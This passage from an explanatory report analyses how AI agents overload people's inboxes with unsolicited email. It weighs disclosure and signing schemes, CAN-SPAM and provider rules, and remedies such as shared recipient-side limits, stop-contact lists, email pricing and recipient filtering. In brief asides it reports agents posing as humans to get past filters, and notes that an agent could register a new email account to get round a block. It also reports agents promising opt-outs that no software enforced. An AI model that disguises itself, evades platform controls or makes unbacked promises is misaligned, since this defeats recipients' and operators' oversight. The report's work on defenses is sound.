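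Email has a similar problem. Because iLands agents disclose that they are AI, a recipient can delete all their messages with a single filter, while an agent that poses as a person gets through. Some recipients may treat honest agents better, as Jay did, but an operator who cares only about reaching the inbox has a reason not to disclose.

### Signed requests and agent IDs

Web Bot Auth is an attempt to create a label that others can't copy. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), the service running an agent keeps a private cryptographic key, publishes the matching public key on its own domain, and signs each request the agent makes to a website. The website fetches the public key to check the signature, so an impostor can't pass by just copying the agent's name.

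*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft, states that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent". The signature also doesn't show that the agent is harmless, and an operator can abandon one address for its keys and set up another. The draft is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them when they return. The agent that wrote to Schneier could use a signature to declare itself, but websites could still turn it away, since they can treat signed and unsigned requests however they like.

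Adoption was still partial in late 2026. An IETF working group took on the draft on 1 September, but it was not yet a finished standard. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's agent service were signing requests, while Google signed only some of its agent's requests and called the work experimental. Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October without announcing it, and few of the agent's requests carried a signature by the end of the month (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*).

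Other proposals would add more information. The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (May 2026) describes a machine-readable card listing an agent's identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) reports that in August Cloudflare announced wallets for agents with an optional identity. No single body is in charge of these efforts. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists at least eight organisations working on AI standards, but finds less duplication than one might expect.

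The proposal most relevant to independence is the Hashed User ID in Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). Thousands of people may use the same agent service, and a website normally sees only the service. The Hashed User ID is a code, computed from other data, that distinguishes one user's account without giving the website the user's name. A website can use the ID to act against one abusive account without blocking everyone else on the service, according to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026). Cloudflare also announced a coalition to take agent identity to standards bodies, but did not name its members.

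With such an ID, a website could tell whether 40 visits from one service came from 40 accounts or from one. But the number of accounts can be very different from the number of people, as it was on Moltbook. Counting accounts would be more useful if the service made it hard to open a second one, for example by requiring a payment card.

These schemes cover visits to websites, but Sebo's problem was email. Email already has a common signing standard called DKIM. The sending domain signs its messages, and the recipient's mail provider can check that they came from that domain. DKIM can confirm that an email came from iLands, but not which owner's agent wrote it. iLands could add a code for each owner to its outgoing messages, so that recipients could count owners without learning their names. But codes from different platforms wouldn't match, so someone with agents on both iLands and Organ would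 still look like two people.

Two American bills, the federal Stealth Bot Prohibition Act and a New York bill covering news sites, would require bots that read websites to disclose their identity and purpose. Bailey and Vartanian (2026) oppose both in *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots*, partly because journalists and researchers sometimes need to collect public information anonymously. One of the pair works at the Internet Archive, which relies on crawlers. They also point out that a company could disclose its identity, access a news site 10,000 times a minute and still comply with the New York bill. Similarly, if 40 agents each named their owner and wrote to Sebo once, disclosure would do little to reduce his mail.

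## Limiting contact: what works when every sender is within its own limit

A limit of one email a day per agent doesn't cap how many emails one person receives. If 40 different agents each wrote to Sebo once that week, the limit would have let every email through. In principle, it would have allowed all 27,000 agents on iLands to write to him every day.

Companies that provide email accounts for agents offer sender-side limits of this kind. Nylas limits how much an account can send in a day, how much a customer's accounts can send in a month, and how fast they can send. InboxAPI, a similar service, states that its limits work the same "regardless of who's on the receiving end". Such limits prevent some nuisances. The blog AI Weirdness describes an agent that sent six emails within a minute, which a speed limit would have stopped.

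Per-sender limits are a poor way to deal with convergence. To cut the number of emails Sebo received from 40 to ten by limiting all senders evenly, iLands would have had to stop three-quarters of all its agents' email, including email to people who had never heard from an agent before.

*Deliverability Is a Commons*, a post about sales email by the software company Civic, distinguishes a usage cap, which limits how much work a system does, from an audience cap, which limits how often it contacts the same people. With only a usage cap, a system can use its whole monthly allowance contacting the same 3,000 people. But Civic's audience cap covers only one company's mail, so forty companies could each have one and still all write to Sebo in the same week.

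### What the existing rules would have caught

The CAN-SPAM Act, the US law on commercial email, fits these emails better than Spamhaus's definition of spam because it sets no minimum number of emails. According to the FTC, which enforces it, the Act covers any message whose main purpose is to advertise or promote a product or service, including messages between businesses. Each email that breaks the rules can cost the sender up to $53,088. An offer of a $20 research brief probably counts as commercial, a question about embodiment doesn't, and an appeal for donations is hard to classify.

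However, the Act allows unsolicited email if senders meet certain conditions and let people opt out, according to the legal reference service Practical Law. Forty senders who meet the conditions can each email the same stranger once. A sender has ten business days to honor an opt-out, according to a summary by the consultancy Tectonic. At September's rate, Sebo would receive about 80 more emails in that time.

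How many agents one opt-out covers also depends on who counts as the sender. If iLands is the sender, a single request covers every agent on the platform. If each agent's owner is the sender, Sebo would have to make 40 requests, and an agent created the next day could still write to him.

On 10 September Smith wrote that iLands' approach "does not respect CAN-SPAM laws". He didn't give a reason, but the Act requires commercial email to include opt-out instructions and a postal address. The iLands email that Jay reprinted includes the promise "no follow-up spam" but has neither of these, though he may have trimmed it.

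European rules are stricter because they generally require consent before anyone sends marketing email to an individual. This works however many senders there are, because each one needs permission before its first email. But the rules cover only marketing, and many countries make exceptions for work addresses, which are the ones agents tend to find.

Mail providers' rules apply only to much larger senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click. *Google and Yahoo Bulk Sender Requirements*, a compliance checklist, gives the same threshold for Yahoo and dates similar Microsoft rules to May 2025. Google's rules cover mail to personal Gmail accounts, and Google began enforcing them more strictly in November 2025, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. For iLands to reach 5,000,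 about 6.5% of its October population would have had to write to a personal Gmail address on the same day. Someone who follows the recipe Sloan describes and has a model email 500 strangers from an ordinary account sends a tenth of the threshold.

One part of these rules does combine complaints about separate agents. tianpan.co's *Your Agent's Outbox Is Your Next Deliverability Incident* (2026) explains that Gmail and Yahoo judge mail by its sending domain. Bulk senders must keep their spam complaint rate below 0.3%. Since iLands agents write from the company's domain, complaints about one agent can make it harder for all of them to reach an inbox. This may already be happening, as Koebler reported in December that many of the latest iLands emails were about how most spam filters stop the agents.

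But the complaint rate is an average over everyone who gets the mail. If a platform's agents sent 20,000 emails in a week and Sebo reported all 40 he received, his reports would bring the rate to 0.2%, and the platform would stay within the limit as long as hardly anybody else complained.

People use an unsubscribe button if it is easy to find. Salesforce, which sends marketing email for other companies, saw unsubscribe rates rise among its 100 largest senders between February and August 2025, and partly credits mailbox providers' simpler buttons. But an unsubscribe button can't prevent a first email, and it covers one sender at a time. Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* advises senders to send only as much email as their recipients expect. This is sensible, but an agent writing to Sebo has no way to know about the other 39.

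### A limit that belongs to the recipient

A recipient-side limit caps the emails one person gets from all agents combined. Network engineers often do this with a standard method called a token bucket, but iLands already calls its credits "tokens", so this section uses "permissions" instead. Each person has a bucket that gains one permission a day and holds at most three. An agent must use one permission for each email it sends that person, whoever owns the agent.

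The check before each email has three steps:

1. The platform's mail server puts the recipient's address into a standard form and computes a hash of it. A hash is a short code that always comes out the same for the same address, and nobody can directly turn it back into the address.
2. The server sends the hash to a counter. The counter looks up *b*, the number of permissions left after the last email, and *t*, the number of days since then. The bucket now holds min(3, *b* + *t*) permissions. Someone with no record has a full bucket.
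3. If the bucket holds at least one permission, the counter subtracts one and the server sends the email. Otherwise the server refuses to send it.

The counter has to check and subtract in a single operation, or two agents asking at the same moment could both get the last permission. Once the recipient has replied to an agent, that agent needs no further permissions to continue the conversation.

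A week can start with at most three permissions, and seven more arrive during it, so 40 requests in a week yield at most ten emails. If each email takes two minutes, Sebo would spend 20 minutes on them instead of 80. If all 40 agents tried on the same morning, three would get through. Smith would have received at most six emails in three days instead of a dozen or more. Futurism received an average of only one email every three days, so the limit would have made little difference unless those emails came in bursts.

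The numbers three and one are arbitrary, and recipients should be able to choose their own. A reporter who wants tips might allow 20 a day, and a philosopher finishing a book might allow none.

A refusal also gives the agent information it now lacks. If the server refuses the agent's email to Sebo, the agent can conclude that he has had enough for the moment and try somebody else. In the earlier example of a shared ranking, the first-ranked person would get one email a day instead of 33. If the refused agents then chose again from the same ranking, about 60 people would get one a day, and everyone else would get fewer.

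The server should refuse the extra emails rather than queue them. With a queue, the 40 emails from the week of 9 September would have kept arriving until the middle of October. First come, first served is a crude way to choose which ten get through, because it favors the agents that ask most often. A platform could instead collect each day's requests and draw one at random.

### Five buckets or one

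Suppose five platforms each run their own bucket for Sebo. Each may send him ten emails a week, so their combined cap is 50, and his 40 September emails would fit under it with eight from each platform. As with per-agent limits, every platform stays within its limit and the inbox still fills up. To keep the cap at ten, the platforms have to share one counter.

Many mail servers already look up the sender of each incoming message in a shared blocklist such as Spamhaus's. A shared counter would need a similar lookup before each outgoing message.

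Getting the platforms to join is harder. If four of the five share a counter and the fifth ignores it, Sebo could get ten emails from the four and eight from the fifth. The fifth platform even gains when the others send less, because its agents are writing to a less crowded inbox. An agent on a private server, such as the one that wrote to Shevlin in February, doesn't belong to any platform that could join.

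The recipient's mail provider should probably keep count of the emails that agents send. Gmail handles all the email sent to a Gmail user, so it would not need any platform's cooperation. However, it would need to recognise the agents, and emails from an agent posing as a person would not count towards the limit. The provider could give operators a reason to disclose their agents by promising to put declared agents' emails in the main inbox until the recipient's limit is reached. Some operators would still disguise the emails that went over the limit.

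Spammers already disguise their volume in a similar way, by making their mail look like many small flows. The email expert John Levine pointed this out in a July 2025 discussion on the mailing list of NANOG (2025), a group for people who run networks. This is called snowshoe spamming, after the way a snowshoe spreads a person's weight. Splitting the mail defeats any limit on individual senders, but a limit on the recipient's side still works if the counter recognises the small flows as mail from agents.

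### How people could abuse or break the counter

Someone could use up a person's permissions to keep other agents away. A company that wanted to block its rivals' pitches to a journalist would need three emails to empty the bucket and one a day to keep it empty. At the earlier guess of 20 cents an email, keeping it empty would cost $1.40 a week.

The counter could make blocking harder by allowing each owner only one permission per recipient per month, so that a blocker would need about 30 owner accounts. This would not have stopped a blocker on Moltbook, where anyone could register unlimited agents. *TPM Email Attestation* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, would tie every sender's identity to a physical security chip, so 30 identities would require 30 machines. *Hardware Email Attestation* (2026) applies the idea only to automated senders such as AI agents, on the grounds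 that people writing their own email would lose too much privacy. Even a successful blocker would keep out only agents, since people could still write to the journalist.

The counter could also reveal who is getting a lot of mail. A plain hash gives little protection, because anybody can hash the addresses in a university's staff directory and look for matches. Mixing a secret key into the hash stops outsiders from doing this, but a platform with the key could still ask about a person to see whether their bucket is empty. Platforms can snoop this way if asking doesn't use up a permission, but if it does, they can empty a bucket without sending anything. A reasonable compromise would be to return any permission that a platform doesn't use within an hour, and to expel platforms that often ask without sending.

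At least the counter doesn't need to keep records for long. A bucket is always full again three days after the last email, so whoever runs the counter can delete the record then and never build up a history of who was popular. The monthly limit for each owner would need longer records, but each platform could keep those for its own owners.

The most serious objection is that a limit can refuse an email that matters. In mid-May curl received 18 security reports in 24 hours. A bucket of three would have stopped at least 14 of them, and one of those could easily have described a dangerous flaw. An address for security reports therefore needs a much higher limit or none. So does a journalist's address for confidential sources, because they would not want any counter to record that they had written.

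For ordinary inboxes, an agent with something urgent to report can ask its owner to send the email personally. An "urgent" label would soon become meaningless if any agent could use it. Ada's *Trusted senders*, the documentation for a customer-service agent, describes a gentler limit. If a sender's system floods the agent with messages, the agent stops answering until the burst ends but still stores every message where staff can read it. A mail provider could also put extra emails in a separate folder. No emails would be lost, but the senders would not find out that the inbox was full.

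The number of messages is also a poor measure of the work they contain. The scanner's November email to curl contained 45 findings but would have used only one permission. Each address has its own bucket, so a person with a work address and a private one gets twice the mail.

### Choosing at random, waiting and checking for earlier emails

Agents could avoid much of the crowding by picking at random among suitable people. If 40 agents each chose one of 20 equally suitable philosophers, each philosopher would get two emails on average, and the busiest would typically get about five. If each agent instead picked two philosophers at random and wrote to the one with fewer recent emails, a method web servers use to share out work, the busiest would usually get three. This version needs a counter too, and in both versions software has to make the random choice, because the agents in the Minority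 Game mostly ignored the random numbers they had. Neither version helps when only one person will do, as with the agent that found a mistake on Smith's website and could not have reported it to a different newsletter.

Random delays are another technique from web servers, where they stop thousands of programs from reconnecting at the same instant after a failure. If every agent waited a random time of up to a month, Sebo's 40 emails would arrive at a rate of one or two a day on average, but he would still get all 40. Delays are more useful if each agent checks, just before sending, whether the recipient has since answered another agent or asked them all to stop.

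Deduplication can be that check. Sales teams already do something similar. According to *Email Management*, a part of the software company GitLab's staff handbook, GitLab should stop emailing a potential customer while one of its partner companies is in contact with them. Under a strict version on iLands, only the first agent could have written to Sebo, and 39 others would have had to find someone else. That is in effect a bucket with one permission and no refill. If the first message had been a sales pitch, the rule would also have stopped the one agent with a good question. Comparing the content of the drafts would allow for that, but the platform would have to decide when two questions about AI consciousness are the same.

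### Stop-contact lists

With a stop-contact list, one request ends all contact. The closest existing model for iLands may be RealScout, a marketing platform for estate agents. If somebody reports one estate agent's email as spam and the mail provider passes the complaint on, RealScout stops automated email to that address from every estate agent on the platform. Only written consent from the person lifts the block. The estate agents are independent of one another, much like the owners on iLands, but the list works because they all send through the same system.

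A project can easily promise an opt-out list and forget to build it. Dutch AI Agency's *Code-as-promise* describes a project whose AI agents sent cold emails saying "Reply STOP and we will not email again" before any software enforced that promise. The project then added a check that runs before each email. On other channels, it still relies on the sender reading the rule before acting. A promise like the one in Jay's email from iLands may likewise be a line that the model wrote, with no software to enforce it.

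Sharing an opt-out list between companies is harder. Under CAN-SPAM, according to Tectonic's summary, a company may give the address of someone who has opted out only to a firm it has hired to help it comply, so a shared list would probably have to go through such a firm. In 2004 the FTC advised Congress against a national do-not-email registry, partly because spammers could have used it as a list of working addresses.

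### Putting a price on each email

Senders can avoid a per-agent limit by splitting the mail among more agents, but they can't avoid a price that way, because 40 emails cost the same whether they come from one agent or 40.

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making the sender's computer solve a moderately hard puzzle for each message. A few seconds of computing would hardly inconvenience a person writing to a friend, but would be prohibitive for somebody sending millions of messages. It would not limit an AI agent either, because a few seconds of computing costs far less than a cent and the agent already spends about 20 cents on the email.

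Charging senders money for each email could work better. If an agent selling $20 briefs had to pay an extra $1 per email, roughly the value of two minutes of the recipient's time, its break-even point would rise from one sale per 100 emails to one per 17. That would give it a good reason to choose recipients carefully.

Attention bonds, which economists proposed in the 2000s, charge only for unwelcome mail. The sender puts up a sum, which the recipient can keep or return. With a $2 bond, an agent whose emails annoy nine recipients in ten would lose an average of $1.80 per email, while one that annoys one in ten would lose 20 cents. But a flat price or bond doesn't respond to crowding, since the fortieth email to Sebo would cost no more than the first. To do so, the amount would have to rise as his bucket emptied. Rich operators could also buy as much attention as they liked.

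In the NANOG discussion of paid stamps for email, Levine asked who would issue the stamps and who would decide whether they were real. Nobody has settled this for email as a whole. A platform could avoid the question by charging its own agents in its own credits. iLands could add 1,000 tokens to the cost of an email right away, but it would have to decide whether the dollar goes to Sebo or to iLands.

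### Letting the recipient's agent read the mail

Some people already use agents of their own to sort their email. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes testing three assistants, from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, that summarise his mail each morning and list what he needs to answer. At first he also checked the inbox himself. After a few months he was comfortable leaving the sorting to the agents, although he still won't let them write his replies.

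Having the recipient's own agent filter messages needs no cooperation from senders, and it works on agents that pretend to be people. But its mistakes are hard to notice, because a person who never sees an email can't tell whether the agent was right to hide it. Senders will also learn to write for the filter. Jay expects this to become an arms race in which one machine pitches, another rejects the pitch, and the humans pay for both. If most people's filters run on the same few models, a message that gets past one will tend to get past the others.

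A list of approved senders is simpler and much stricter. Vida's *Email*, the documentation for a service that gives agents email addresses, calls such a list the safest default for an agent's own inbox. The setting doesn't restrict whom the agent may write to. A philosopher who used the same default would avoid unwanted email but would also block first emails from students at other universities.

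### Kgomo's record of who authorised the contact

Kgomo would rather make someone answerable for each message. He argues that an agent's right to contact a stranger should come with "a verifiable account of its delegation". The email would have to disclose that an agent is writing, whose authority it is using, what that authority allows, and how to reach a person who can stop the agent or answer for it. He also suggests that the email could carry a stamp that traces it back to a human.

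The part about what the authority allows goes beyond an agent ID or a signature, which shows only where a message came from. Kgomo gives the example of Sam Ellis's email to Ord, pointing out that human review of what Ellis publishes doesn't mean a human had approved the email.

His proposal would make other limits easier to enforce, because a counter could tell 40 owners from one and a request to stop would reach somebody able to act on it. It would not reduce the number of emails by itself, since 40 properly authorised agents could still write to Sebo in one week, but it might make some owners more careful, particularly if they had to approve each new recipient. Nylas already recommends that a human decide whether an agent should write to a new person outside the company. Jay suggests a similar rule, that an agent should contact only people its owner would have contacted personally, which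 makes the sender spend some human time too.

### What anyone has tried on agents

The table assumes that 40 agents with different owners all want to email the same person in one week.

| Measure | Emails that person gets | Where it comes from, and any trial on agents | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of one a day per agent | 40 | Email; similar limits in use for agents | Platforms, email services |
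| Shared bucket of three, plus one a day | at most 10 | Computer networks; no known trial | Platforms together, or a mail provider for its own users |
| Random choice among 20 people | about 2 | Web servers; agents in a game mostly ignored random numbers | Operators, platforms |
| Random delays | 40, more spread out | Web servers; no known trial | Operators, platforms |
| Strict deduplication | 1 | Sales teams; under review at iLands | Platforms |
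| Stop-contact list | none after the request | Email marketing; in use for agents, with no published counts | Platforms, lawmakers |
| Price or bond | depends on the price | Proposals for email; no known trial | Platforms, mail providers |
| Filtering by the recipient's agent | 40 arrive, few need reading | Spam filters; individuals now use it | The recipient |
| Record of who authorised contact | up to 40 | Kgomo's proposal; no known trial | Platforms, or mail providers as a condition of delivery |
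| Instruction not to send unsolicited email | none if the agents obey | AI Village tried it | The operator |

The AI Village trial is the best documented of these, and it went fairly well. According to AI Digest, after the programmers Guido van Rossum and Dan Abramov complained, the agents wrote guidelines for kindness based on consent and began building a site where people could sign up to receive it. The operator then gave the agents its instruction. Early results were good, but no count has been published, and instructing a handful of one's own agents is far easier than persuading thousands of owners.

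Willison first thought the operator should have switched off the agents' email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register for a free account elsewhere. The same workaround would weaken any check a platform builds into its own mail server, so platforms would need to instruct their agents as well as block them.

iLands has done less, at least in public. In his apology to Sebo, Tang wrote that the company had added an unsubscribe option and was still reviewing "cross-agent deduplication, rate limits, and stop-contact controls". Koebler confirmed that the new link lets people opt out of all iLands email. If it works, it is the strongest remedy in the table for somebody who never wants to hear from iLands again. It does nothing for a person who would welcome one good question a week.

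There is no good evidence that contacts fell afterwards. The small drop in Sebo's daily rate around that time means little, and it is unclear whether he used the link. Koebler didn't use it, so the emails he was still getting in December can't show whether it works.

Koebler's inbox suggests that iLands had not introduced a strict recipient-side limit. A bucket that held at most three permissions and gained one a day would have let through at most 87 emails between 15 September and 8 December, but Koebler reports having "hundreds upon hundreds". Some of these may be older, and others may belong to conversations he started, but that probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

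iLands seems to have the records it would need for such a limit. When Koebler asked for comment, Tang looked up all of the platform's interactions with him. A recipient-side counter would do a much simpler version of that search before each email, instead of after a journalist asks.
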